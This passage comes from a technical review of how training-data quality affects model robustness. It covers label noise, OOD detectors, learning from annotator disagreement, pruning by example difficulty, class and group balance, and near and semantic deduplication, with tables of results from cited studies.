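For example, suppose every irrelevant weight is 0.1, the average push is 0.5, the spread is 1 and the highest total is 2. With 50 irrelevant features, the combined push is 2.5, and the theorem guarantees that at least 22% of the positive answers flip. With 100 features, the combined push is 5, and the guarantee rises to 99%. The combined push grows in proportion to the number of features, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number.

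More data can therefore also make a model less robust. In a simulation with one useful feature, 299 irrelevant ones and 20% of the labels flipped, larger training sets raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy. At a fixed error rate, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise.

The simulated shift was close to a worst case, because the researchers used the trained model's weights to push each irrelevant feature in the direction that did the most damage. As they turned the shift away from that direction, the positive link between ID and OOD accuracy gradually returned. A real change of season or camera is unlikely to match a model's weaknesses so closely.

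In the satellite experiment, the positive link also returned among models that hadn't memorised all the noisy labels, although it was weaker than with clean labels. Early stopping, which means ending training before the model fits every example, limits this memorisation because networks mostly memorise wrong labels late in training. It also makes irrelevant features less necessary. These models also included narrower networks and ones with stronger penalties on large weights, so the experiment doesn't isolate early stopping. It does suggest that a team that can't afford to clean its labels can avoid some of the damage by not training a model until it memorises them.

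The comparison also makes cleaning look more effective than it is in practice. The clean-label models trained without any flipped labels, as if every error had been corrected, but real cleaning misses some errors and deletes some good examples.

### Recognising unfamiliar images

Robustness also includes detecting when an input is unlike anything in the training data, so that a person can take over. Many systems do this with an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, a formula that uses a trained classifier's outputs or internal values to score how unfamiliar an image is. *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) tested 20 detectors on 396 classifiers, some trained on clean labels and others on noisy ones.

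Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector scores a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. With only 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the median across all models fell by more than 5%. The study compared real human errors with artificial ones at the same overall rate. The table gives the best result on CIFAR-10 for the simplest detector, which treats an image as unfamiliar when the classifier's top probability is low:

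| Share of wrong labels | AUROC with human errors | AUROC with errors spread at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| 9% | 85.2% | 82.4% |
| 17% | 85.1% | 80.7% |
| 40% | 82.5% | 80.1% |

Most of the loss occurs by the time 9% of the labels are wrong. For this detector, cutting the error rate from 40% to 9% would therefore help less than cutting it from 9% to zero, which is usually harder.

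Human errors did less damage than random ones overall, but an ordinary accuracy test would not show the difference because the classifiers' accuracy was about the same. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that when people's mistakes cluster on certain classes or kinds of image, a classifier can learn to be unsure about those and confident elsewhere. Random errors make it less confident about everything. On Clothing1M, however, 15 of the 20 detectors had a lower best score with the real errors than with random ones.

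Even with clean labels, most of the detectors were also little better than chance at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the classifier had got wrong. Cleaner labels help mainly by reducing the number of images the classifier gets wrong. Detectors that measure how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images worked best with noisy labels, and early stopping helped nearly all the methods.

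Some of these distance-based detectors use labels to calculate what a typical image of each class looks like. Two of them worked better with the large training set, whose labels could be wrong, than with a small, clean validation set. An average over many examples can be accurate despite a good number of errors, so it isn't always worth giving up data to get cleaner labels.

### When annotators disagree

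Everything so far assumes that each image has one right label. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 judgements of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 51 per image. Instead of choosing one label for each image, they trained networks on the full spread of answers. If 60% of people called a blurry image a cat and 40% called it a dog, the network's target was 60% cat and 40% dog. They trained control networks on the usual single label.

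The researchers did this with eight network designs, using 9,000 images at a time, and tested the networks on increasingly unfamiliar pictures. In the hardest test, ImageNet-Far, the networks had to class gazelles as deer and zebras as horses, for example.

| Test | Accuracy with single labels | Accuracy with the spread of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Other CIFAR-10 images | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% |

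The odds of a right answer rose by about 8% on both tests, which is roughly what one would expect if the networks had become better all round. Peterson and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose more on the less familiar images, but the same change in odds shifts accuracy more near 50% than near 85%. The result is good evidence that human disagreement is useful for training, but weak evidence that it adds effective robustness.

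The benefit was clearer in the networks' confidence. Those trained on the spread of answers were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right, which matters in a system that passes doubtful cases to a person. Cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as a model gives the right answer a lower probability, fell by 29% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on ImageNet-Far.

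Some of the benefit may come from information about which classes people confuse, rather than which images. The researchers also tried giving every image in a class the same target, the average distribution of people's answers for that class. This was usually somewhat less effective than using individual targets, but for one model design it gave a slightly lower cross-entropy on new photographs (0.32 against 0.35).

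These results are compatible with memorised noise being harmful. A random wrong label on a clear photograph forces a model to rely on irrelevant features. A single confident label on an ambiguous photograph may have much the same effect, because the image doesn't justify that confidence. Correcting the label helps when the photograph is clear, but an ambiguous photograph may have no correct label.

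Collecting fifty labels per image would be far too expensive for most training sets. But about 30% of the images accounted for most of the disagreement, so a team could collect a few labels for every image and pay for more only where people disagree.

### Keep every vote or take the majority?

Most datasets with several labels per example keep only the majority vote. In *How many labelers do you have?* (2022, revised October 2026), Cheng, Asi and Duchi work out mathematically when this helps. In their model, m annotators sort each example into one of two classes. The annotators all apply the same rule but make more mistakes on examples near the boundary between the classes. A linear classifier learns the boundary from either all the votes or the majority votes alone.

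If the classifier's assumptions about how people make mistakes are right, training on every vote is better than training on the majority label. With m annotators per example, the variance of the estimated boundary direction shrinks in proportion to 1/m using all the votes, but only to 1/√m using majority labels. Ignoring constants, 25 annotators cut the variance to 1/25 with all the votes and to 1/5 with majority labels. Majority voting loses information because a 13–12 split and a 25–0 split produce the same label. It also makes the classifier's confidence reflect how often a majority is right rather than how often a single annotator is.

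If those assumptions are wrong, for example because annotators differ in skill and the classifier doesn't account for it, training on all the votes can do worse than training on majority votes. A classifier trained on all the votes keeps a fixed error in how it models the annotators, and extra votes per example eventually stop helping, while one trained on majority votes keeps improving, though slowly. On very noisy tasks, where the labels of most examples are close to a coin toss, majority voting does nearly as well as using all the votes even if the assumptions are right.

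Cheng and colleagues tested these predictions on real labels. One dataset had 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, each photograph with 39 labels from online workers. Using all the labels gave better accuracy and more realistic confidence than using the majority vote. The two methods differed little overall on Peterson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 judgements, because annotators were unanimous on more than 80% of the images. Using all the labels was again better on the 441 images with at most 90% agreement.

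A third test used artificial annotators, which made it possible to compare more methods. Software that estimates each annotator's reliability produced better single labels than a majority vote, and its results improved further when it gave probabilities instead. Keeping every vote worked best, but the simulation was designed so that the classifier's assumptions were correct. None of the three tests involved a distribution shift, so they support keeping disagreement to improve accuracy and calibration, but they don't measure whether it improves robustness to such a shift.

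Cheng and colleagues recommend that datasets normally include the individual labels, because users can aggregate them later but can't recover them from aggregated labels. ImageNet's creators, for example, no longer have the individual answers behind its labels.

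## Can a filter tell a hard example from a bad one?

A filter based on a model's errors can't reliably tell a hard example from a bad one, because models get both wrong. Confident learning, described in the previous section, at least looks specifically for wrong labels. Data pruning scores every training example, often by difficulty, and deletes those at one end of the ranking.

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into dogs and wolves. One photograph shows a wolf asleep on a sofa, correctly labelled "wolf". Another shows a husky mislabelled "wolf". The model gives each photograph a 10% probability of being a wolf. Any score calculated from that 10% will be the same for both, even though the first photograph could help the model recognise wolves in odd places and the second teaches it that a husky is a wolf.

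### How the scores work

The simplest score is the loss, the penalty that training is designed to reduce. For a classifier it is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the example's label. Both wolf photographs have a loss of −ln 0.1, or 2.30. If the model gives a photograph's label a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11.

EL2N, short for "error L2 norm", is the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the label:

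EL2N = ‖(predicted probabilities) − (1 for the labelled class, 0 for the others)‖₂.

For the two wolf photographs, the model is off by 0.9 on "dog" and 0.9 on "wolf", so the EL2N score is √(0.9² + 0.9²) = 1.27, out of a maximum of 1.41. Calculating EL2N takes little compute because a team can do it after a short training run of about ten epochs (passes through the data).

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, used the whole course of training instead of one moment. They recorded the probability pₑ that the model gave to an example's label at the end of each epoch e. Over E epochs, the example's confidence is the average and its variability is the standard deviation:

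confidence μ = (1/E) Σ pₑ  variability σ = √[(1/E) Σ (pₑ − μ)²].

Three invented examples show what the two numbers separate:

| Probability of the label over five epochs | Confidence | Variability | Region of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.03 | Easy to learn |
| 0.20, 0.80, 0.30, 0.90, 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.29 | Ambiguous |
| 0.10, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | Hard to learn |

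Variability can separate ambiguous examples from hard-to-learn ones, which a single loss can't do. The model's predictions for the ambiguous example keep changing during training, while it consistently gives the hard-to-learn example's label a low probability. A clear photograph with a wrong label should end up in the last row, but the wolf on the sofa might too.

### Training on the most ambiguous third

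Swayamdipta and colleagues scored the examples in four English-language datasets with RoBERTa, a strong language model of the time, then trained new models on one third of each dataset. They tested the new models on data from the same source and on out-of-distribution (OOD) tests that other researchers had built separately or designed to make models fail. The table gives OOD accuracy for three of the datasets. In WinoGrande, a model picks the noun that fits a gap; in SNLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from another; and in QNLI, it judges whether a sentence answers a question.

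| Training data | WinoGrande | SNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86.0% | 61.8% | 81.7% |
| A random third | 85.6% | 60.4% | 78.3% |
| The third with the lowest confidence | 87.2% | 62.0% | 83.3% |
| The most ambiguous third | 87.6% | 63.5% | 83.9% |

Training on the most ambiguous third of the data gave higher scores than training on the full dataset on all three out-of-distribution tests. In-distribution accuracy fell by one point on WinoGrande and barely changed on the other two datasets. Better out-of-distribution scores without better in-distribution scores look like effective robustness, but confirming that would require a curve fitted to baseline models. The gains are modest, and the SNLI figures are the best of three training runs, not the average.

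On WinoGrande, a model trained on the easiest third of the examples, those with the highest confidence, was less accurate than one trained on a random third, both in and out of distribution. It scored 69.4% in-distribution and 83.9% out-of-distribution.

Easy examples were still necessary. Models trained on only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande, or less, performed at chance, although random subsets of the same size worked. Replacing a tenth of the ambiguous 17% with easy examples was enough to make training work. In-distribution accuracy was then higher than with a random subset, but out-of-distribution accuracy was no better.

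None of this saves computing the first time, because the team has to train a model on the full dataset to find out which third to keep.

### How many low-confidence examples are wrong?

To find mislabelled examples, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of WinoGrande's labels, retrained the model and fitted a simple classifier that perfectly separated flipped labels from untouched ones using only the model's confidence. They then ran the classifier on the original datasets, where it flagged 31 of about 40,000 examples in WinoGrande and about 15,000 of 500,000 in SNLI.

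Two of the researchers relabelled samples without seeing the original labels. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the unflagged ones. In SNLI, the figures were 76% and 4%.

Low confidence is a good sign that something is wrong with an example, but about a quarter of SNLI's flagged examples had nothing wrong with them. If the sample is representative, deleting all 15,000 would remove some 3,600 sound examples that the model found especially difficult. The perfect result on flipped labels overstates how well low confidence identifies errors, because the researchers flipped labels only on easy examples, where errors are much easier to catch than on borderline cases.

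These numbers also help explain how the low-confidence third could improve OOD accuracy even if low confidence often means a wrong label. A third of SNLI is around 167,000 examples, so the 15,000 flagged examples make up at most 9% of it. The errors are concentrated at the bottom of the ranking and most of the examples above them are just difficult, so a team's choice of cut-off matters as much as its choice of score.

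On SNLI examples with several annotators, people also agreed less when the model's confidence was low. Variability added little information about agreement beyond what confidence provided. Some of the examples a filter would remove as noise therefore reflect the kind of disagreement that the previous section showed improved training.

### Keep the easy examples or the hard ones?

Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2026), in *Why Less Is More (Sometimes)*, work out mathematically which examples to keep. Their model has two classes separated by a flat boundary. Each example x is a random point, and three directions matter: w\*, which gives the true labels, w_g, which gives the possibly wrong labels in the training data, and w_o, which the filter uses to judge difficulty. With a threshold α, the two rules are:

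- keep hard: keep x if |x · w_o| ≤ α, so that it lies near the filter's boundary
- keep easy: keep x if |x · w_o| ≥ α, so that it lies far from it

A stricter version also requires the training label to match the label that the filter itself would give, which is sign(x · w_o).

The share of wrong labels is the angle between w_g and w\* divided by 180°, so at 18°, 10% of the labels are wrong. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that, with plentiful data and an almost perfect filter, the best way to choose a given fraction of examples to keep depends on how accurate the labels are. Keeping the hard examples gives the lowest error if the labels are almost perfect too, but keeping the easy ones does if the labels are flawed.

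The reason is that label errors in this model collect near the boundary. In the 18° case, with a filter that uses the true boundary, about 42% of the labels are wrong among the hardest tenth of the examples and practically none are wrong among the easiest tenth. Points near the boundary are the most useful for locating it, but only if their labels are reliable.

The theorem requires an excellent filter in both cases. That is a big assumption, because a team with such a filter could use it to correct the labels instead of deleting examples. In practice, teams score examples with a model that makes many of the same mistakes as the one they're about to train.

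The theorem also compares ways of pruning to a given size, but doesn't address whether to prune at all. Dohmatob and colleagues tested that in simulations with 100 or 5,000 examples and with perfect or flawed labels. Keeping everything was best in three of the four combinations. A small set of hard examples was best only with 5,000 examples and perfect labels. A hard-example filter works best on data that is already abundant and clean, whereas people often describe pruning as a remedy for messy data.

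They found a similar switch on ImageNet, using one model both to label the images and to judge their difficulty. Keeping the easy images worked better when that model had trained on 160,000 images, while keeping the hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million.

The theory may also explain why language models trained on worked maths solutions sometimes do better with less data and sometimes with more. On the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, a model trained on 1,000 selected problems scored 56.7%, against 53.3% for one trained on the full pool of 59,000. On the hardest AIME questions, scores rose with more data, from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 52.1% with 10,000 and 64.9% with a million. Dohmatob and colleagues suggest that the underlying model was already strong on typical problems and only needed refining, but was weak on the hardest ones and needed more examples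 to learn them.

I'd be careful with that comparison.

The scores come from different papers and different collections of problems. The 2024 AIME also has only 30 questions, so the gap between 53.3% and 56.7% is a single question. The gain on the hardest questions is much larger. If that gain holds up, a small curated set can match a large one on average and still not prepare a model well enough for difficult cases.

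The general form of the theory allows training and test inputs to differ, but the results above assume that both come from the same distribution, so they don't cover new conditions. Tests on ImageNet give some idea of what happens under those conditions. Training on the full dataset gave an average accuracy of 58.2% over 17 sets of distorted or restyled pictures. Dropping the 40% of training images most typical of their cluster lowered this to 57.4%, while dropping the 40% least typical lowered it to 51.6%. The model trained without the least typical images was also worse on ordinary images, so its lower accuracy on the altered ones isn't evidence of a separate loss of robustness.

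### Classes that disappear

Average accuracy can hide the damage when pruning falls mostly on a few classes. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) compared several pruning methods on standard image datasets. One of them, Dynamic Uncertainty, keeps the examples whose label probability varies most during training, much like the ambiguous examples in dataset cartography. With one network design on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it arguably had the best average accuracy, but it had removed some classes completely by the time it had cut the dataset to a tenth.

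A model can't learn a class it has no examples of, but each class makes up only 1% of the CIFAR-100 test set, so losing one lowers average accuracy by at most one percentage point. The method removed the most examples from classes that were already difficult for models. This is probably because the model rarely improved on them during the scoring run, so the probabilities of their labels stayed low and steady.

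Vysogorets and colleagues propose a simple alternative called DRoP. A team trains a model on the full dataset and measures its error rate on each class using separate validation data. The team then keeps a share of each class in proportion to that error rate, choosing the examples at random. Suppose two classes are the same size, the model correctly classifies 90% of one and 70% of the other, and the team wants to keep half the data. The error rates are 10% and 30%, so the team keeps 25% of the easier class and 75% of the harder one.

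Halving CIFAR-100 this way raised accuracy on the worst class to 45.4%, from 35.8% with the full training set. Average accuracy fell by a little under six points.

Random pruning within classes often gave better worst-class accuracy than an existing method, even with exactly the same class sizes. Choosing individual examples by score seems to have undone some of the benefit of choosing good class sizes.

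DRoP doesn't need to distinguish hard examples from mislabelled ones, because it never scores individual examples. But if many of a class's validation labels are wrong, the class will look harder than it is, and DRoP will keep more of its data, including mislabelled examples.

### Equal averages, unequal groups

Balancing the classes doesn't protect smaller groups within them. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept classes as balanced as they could and examined the groups within them. They tested five scores and five ways of choosing examples on ten datasets with known spurious correlations. In one, Waterbirds, 95% of the waterbirds in the training images appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. A model can therefore do well by relying on the background, but then fail on waterbirds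 shown against land.

On Waterbirds, training sets that gave similar average accuracy led to very different worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The table shows worst-group accuracy on four of the datasets after the researchers kept 40% of the data, ranked by EL2N:

| Dataset | Random 40% | Hardest 40% | Easiest 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% |
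| MetaShift (images with misleading backgrounds) | 73.8% | 78.5% | 58.6% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 77.4% | 63.0% | 43.2% |
| CelebA (faces, by hair colour) | 58.9% | 38.3% | 79.0% |

On Waterbirds, the easy images mostly show birds on the expected background, so keeping only those strengthens the spurious correlation, while the hard images include more of the exceptions. Dharmasiri and colleagues found that keeping the hardest 40% of examples by EL2N usually gave more robust models, but on CelebA this was the worst of the three choices and keeping the easiest was the best. Dohmatob and colleagues' theory would predict this reversal for a dataset with unreliable labels, but these accuracies alone aren't enough to show that unreliable labels caused it.

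Scores based on a model's training behaviour carry more of this risk than scores based on how unusual an image looks. Dharmasiri and colleagues measured bias as how many times more often a feature occurs with a class than in the whole dataset, using the most extreme feature-class pair. On a dataset of cars with misleading objects nearby, a random tenth had a bias of 1.92. When they selected by EL2N, the bias ranged from 1.54 for the hardest tenth to 2.0 for the easiest. When they selected by an image's distance from the nearest cluster of similar images, it was 1.92 or 1.93, about the same as for the random tenth, whether they kept the nearest or the farthest images.

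Bad examples became a problem again when the researchers kept only a few per cent of the data. The hardest examples had the lowest bias but often produced poor worst-group accuracy. To separate bias from difficulty, the researchers took the same number of images from each group and varied only which ones they chose. On Waterbirds and the car dataset, the hardest images in each group gave worse results than random ones or the easiest ones. Balancing the groups isn't enough if a group's images are mislabelled or too unusual to learn from.

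Skipping the hardest 3% of examples before selecting helped in several cases where keeping the hardest examples had failed badly. This fits the SNLI figures, where the wrong labels were at the very end of the ranking. Dharmasiri and colleagues suggest favouring difficult examples when the spurious features are unlabelled, but keeping enough data to match the average accuracy of a random subset of the same size.

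### When dropping hard examples helps

In some recent experiments, removing hard examples made models more robust. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, studied models that take both images and text. They had a model answer each training question eight times and called the question hard if all eight answers were wrong. They then fine-tuned the model, which means they trained it further on a particular task.

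Fine-tuning the larger of the two main models on hard photographs alone raised its in-distribution (ID) accuracy by 7 points but cut its accuracy on artistic pictures of the same kinds of objects by 14 points. Hard examples made up only 13.5% of the full training set. Dropping them raised average out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy over two tasks from 57.6% to 62.1%. It also lowered ID accuracy on photographs from 93.7% to 91.4%, so a team that judged this filter by ID accuracy would have rejected it.

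Lu and colleagues found that hard examples caused much larger changes to the model's weights at each step. They suggest that this leads the model to overfit noisy or ambiguous patterns. It is unclear how many of these examples had wrong labels. An answer also had to match the official label exactly, so some photographs may have counted as "hard" because the model gave them another reasonable name.

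This contradicts the cartography results less than it seems to. Swayamdipta and colleagues' low-confidence third includes many examples the model was partly learning, while Lu and colleagues removed only those the model failed every time. The examples the model sometimes got right were useful in both experiments. The type of training also differed, and pushing a model hard towards a few odd examples can do more harm if it already recognises most objects.

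A filter can help even by removing correct examples that were added to improve robustness. In *Enhancing Training Data Quality through Influence Scores for Generalizable Classification*, Bandyopadhyay, Assenmacher and colleagues trained models to detect sexist statements. Their dataset included sexist sentences that people had minimally edited to make them harmless. These edits were meant to stop models from treating words such as "women" as a sign of sexism.

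The non-sexist statements with the highest EL2N scores were often these edited sentences. Removing the hardest non-sexist statements, up to 15% of the data, raised scores on two of three OOD tests. The measure was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a model handles each class:

| Training data | EXIST | EDOS | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 40.5 | 53.4 | 46.5 |
| Hardest non-sexist statements removed | 58.5 | 61.0 | 51.7 |
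| Easiest non-sexist statements removed | 41.1 | 53.6 | 44.5 |

The HateCheck gain was not statistically significant. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues argue that minimal edits are a poor way to teach the distinction and that removing them separates the classes more clearly.

The EXIST gain is large partly because the starting score was low. A model that called every statement in EXIST harmless would score about 34, so the model trained on all the data was barely detecting sexism there. Sexist statements made up 13% of the training data but almost half of EXIST. Removing harmless sentences that contain gendered words probably made the model more likely to call such sentences sexist, which helps on a test with many sexist statements. In use, where most sentences mentioning women are harmless, this could cause more false alarms. When the researchers removed the hardest non-sexist statements, up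 to 60% of the data, the EDOS score fell to 36.2.

Hard examples can also work against a different kind of robustness. In an adversarial attack, someone makes tiny changes to an image to fool a model, and adversarial training prepares a model for this by including such images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, removed either the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images before adversarial training:

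| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest images lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 2.5 points and raised accuracy under attack by 1.6 points, so whether robustness improved depends on what the system has to withstand. A model trained on the 5,000 hardest images could reach 100% accuracy on them under attack, while a model that had not trained on them scored about 0%. The first model had apparently memorised those images and learned little that applied to others.

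Lee and colleagues settle on label smoothing rather than deletion, because the best cut-off for deletion changes with the strength of the attack. Smoothing moves the training target away from complete certainty, and they apply more of it to harder examples. In an earlier test with the same amount of smoothing on every hard example, accuracy under attack rose about as much as with deletion, and ordinary accuracy fell less. Smoothing suits a team that can't tell whether an example is hard or mislabelled, since it limits the harm from a bad label without losing a good example entirely.

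### Checking whether an example is valid

Another approach is to check whether an example is valid, whatever its score. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (Gatere, 2026) describes adapting a speech recogniser to Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin. The defects in the data included missing audio files, inconsistent spelling and notes about background noises that were transcribed as if someone had said them. A person or a simple program can find most of these without measuring how badly a model does on the recording. The project did not broadly remove examples that were hard but valid. Keeping such examples is especially important for languages with little data, because a general-purpose model will probably do badly on much valid speech in those languages.

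It is still difficult to separate hard examples from bad ones. For Kalenjin, the least developed of the three systems, Gatere reports a word error rate of 68.74% on a test subset that excludes transcripts with annotation markers or digits and those shorter than three tokens. Annotation markers are defects in a transcript, but a short transcript may be ordinary speech, such as a one-word answer. Gatere also reports that the recogniser produces too many words for short utterances, and a test without the shortest transcripts will miss much of this failure.

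## Does removing duplicates cost a model anything it needs?

Removing duplicates rarely lowers a model's average scores by much and often raises them, but it can do harm in two ways. The rule used to detect copies can delete pages that differ from others by only a few important words. Deleting copies also removes a sign of quality, because people tend to keep and copy good pages. The effect on robustness is mostly unknown. Of the studies below, only one, on image-text models, ran a standard set of out-of-distribution (OOD) tests, and one on language models ran a smaller check of that kind.

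Deduplication rarely deletes an example unlike everything else in the dataset, because it compares examples with one another. The pruning scores in the previous section rate each example on its own.

### Exact, near and same-meaning copies

*Exact deduplication* removes identical text. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) also looked for identical passages inside documents that otherwise differ. They joined the whole dataset into one long string and sorted every position in it by the text that follows. This placed identical passages side by side, and the program cut repeats of 50 tokens or more.

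*Near deduplication* removes documents that share most of their wording.

*Semantic deduplication* removes items with the same meaning, even if the words or pixels differ. In *SemDeDup*, Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023) used a trained model to turn each of 440 million images into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. Comparing every pair would take too long, so they sorted the images into 50,000 clusters and compared only images in the same cluster. They kept one image from each group whose similarity was above a threshold. One cluster contained about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag.

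Developers now use this method on video too. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes removing about 30% of a video training set and keeping the highest-resolution copy of each video. This makes sense for a model that generates video, but the deleted low-resolution copies might have been more useful for a model that has to recognise things in poor footage.

### How MinHash finds near copies

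MinHash is the usual method for finding near copies in large text datasets. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) explains the MinHash settings used for FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens of English web text.

The program lists every overlapping five-word sequence in each document. The similarity s of two documents is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two combined. To avoid comparing full lists, the program uses a hash function to assign each sequence an effectively random number, and records only the lowest number in each document. Every distinct sequence in the two documents is equally likely to have the lowest number overall, so the two minimums match with probability s.

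FineWeb uses 112 hash functions, split into 14 buckets of 8. Two documents match if all eight minimums agree in at least one bucket. The chance of this in a given bucket is s^8, so the chance that all 14 buckets fail is (1 − s^8)^14, and the chance of a match is

1 − (1 − s^8)^14.

At s = 0.7, s^8 is about 0.058, which gives 56%. Lee and colleagues used 450 buckets of 20, for which the same reasoning gives a much sharper cut-off:

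| Similarity | Chance of a match, 14 buckets of 8 | Chance of a match, 450 buckets of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |

The sharper version needs 80 times as many hashes, and Penedo and colleagues judged that using fewer was worth the extra uncertainty. Lee and colleagues also compared the text of each candidate pair before calling it a duplicate, while in FineWeb one matching bucket is enough. FineWeb's program then links matches into clusters. If A and B both match C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and B don't match each other. The program keeps one document from each cluster at random.

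### When a few words matter

In an invented example, two leaflets give the dose of a medicine, one for adults and one for children. Each has 204 words and therefore 200 five-word sequences. The leaflets differ in four widely spaced words: the patient group, the dose, the interval and the daily limit. Each changed word alters five sequences, so the leaflets share 180 of 220 distinct sequences. That gives a similarity of 0.82 and a 96% chance of a match. If they match, deduplication removes one leaflet, even though the four words that differ are the most important part of it.

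Lee and colleagues found that many near copies in web text and Wikipedia were computer-generated pages that differed only in details like places, products and dates. A model loses little if most of these pages are removed, since many are advertisements. But their examples also include two Wikipedia pages about different categories of the same award, and pages about which films Netflix offers in different countries.

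Semantic deduplication can merge pages whose wording differs too much for MinHash to catch. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tax-rate pages for different jurisdictions, which its semantic method targets as redundant. But a person asking about one state's tax rate needs that state's page.

They were more worried about technical documents, which can look alike because they share specialist terms. They used GPT-4o to judge pairs of documents at different levels of similarity. Even among pairs with similarity scores between 0.99 and 1.00, 37.5% were false matches, and between 0.90 and 0.92, 85% were.

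To reduce false matches, the team deletes a document only if it has more than one match. Each match adds up to eight points, depending on how close it is, and the total must exceed ten. This lowered the false-match rate in the top band to 28%, which is still high. Models trained with semantic deduplication scored higher on benchmarks on average, but the team did not test them on out-of-distribution data.

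### Memorisation, overlap and compute

The strongest argument for deduplication is that it reduces memorisation. C4, a widely used collection of web text, contained one 61-word passage from wedding websites 61,036 times. Lee and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the original C4 and on deduplicated versions, then generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt. After one pass through the original data, 1.9% of the model's output belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens copied word for word from C4. Near deduplication cut this to 0.19% and exact deduplication to 0.14%. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirms that models trained on the deduplicated data memorise less, but notes that any method fast enough for such large datasets will miss some copies.

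Copies of test text in the training set also inflate test scores. Lee and colleagues found that 4.6% of C4's validation documents and 14.4% of those in RealNews, a news collection, had near copies in the training data. They also found that Transformer-XL, an existing model, had a perplexity (lower means better prediction) of 10.1 on test sentences with a near copy in its training data and 23.6 on the rest. Benchmark questions in web text cause a similar problem, which the next section covers.

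This overlap can make deduplication look harmful. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), small models trained on deduplicated C4 had a higher loss on ordinary C4 text than models trained on the original dataset. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that this is because the deduplicated models had memorised less. In their tests, models trained on deduplicated data did worse on validation text that had copies in the original training set, but about as well on unique text.

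Deduplication also saves compute, since it made the datasets up to 19% smaller without making the models worse overall.

Lee and colleagues also tested the C4 models out of distribution, on Wikipedia and news commentary. Near deduplication gave the lowest perplexity on both. This suggests that the benefit carries over to other sources, but Wikipedia and news commentary are mostly edited English, so the results are weak evidence about messy input.

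"Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better" does not investigate the costs of deduplication, but it suggests two possible ones. Deduplication could hurt performance on tasks that depend on memorisation, such as answering factual questions without looking anything up. It could also remove attributions, which often recur across documents, while leaving the content they belong to.

### Better on unfamiliar images?

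Abbas and colleagues claim that semantic deduplication improves out-of-distribution (OOD) performance, a measure of robustness. They trained CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on the full dataset of 440 million pairs, on deduplicated subsets and on random subsets. Their OOD score is the average of six tests, including tests on sketches, artistic pictures and objects in unusual positions.

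| Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 68.7% | 55.9% |
| Deduplicated to 72% | 68.9% | 56.2% |
| Deduplicated to 50% | 68.3% | 55.9% |
| Random 80% | 68.3% | 55.1% |
| Deduplicated to 20% | 60.2% | 51.2% |
| Random 40% | 64.8% | 51.7% |
| Random 20% | 58.9% | 46.3% |

The improvement over the full dataset is at most 0.2 points, which could easily be chance, so "no loss" describes it better than "an increase". The smaller datasets were at a disadvantage because every model made 32 passes through its data, so those with less data trained for fewer steps. When the researchers trained on the half-size set for 75% of the full number of steps, OOD accuracy reached 56.4%.

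On ImageNet, the model trained on the deduplicated half matched the one trained on a random 80% of the data, but it scored 0.8 points higher on the OOD tests. The model trained on the deduplicated fifth was 4.6 points worse on ImageNet than the one trained on a random 40%, but only half a point worse on the OOD tests. This looks like some effective robustness relative to random deletion, perhaps because removing copies leaves unusual images as a larger share of the data. But a few models aren't enough to fit a reliable baseline curve. "Out-of-distribution" is also a loose label for these tests when the model is trained on web images, many of which may resemble the test images (a later section covers experiments that remove such images).

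The averages hide large changes on individual tests. Keeping 63% of the data lowered accuracy on one satellite-image test by 6.4 points and raised it on another by 3.7, so a single test isn't much evidence for or against removing duplicates. The method also didn't take captions into account. If two people described the same photograph differently, the model would train on only one of the descriptions.

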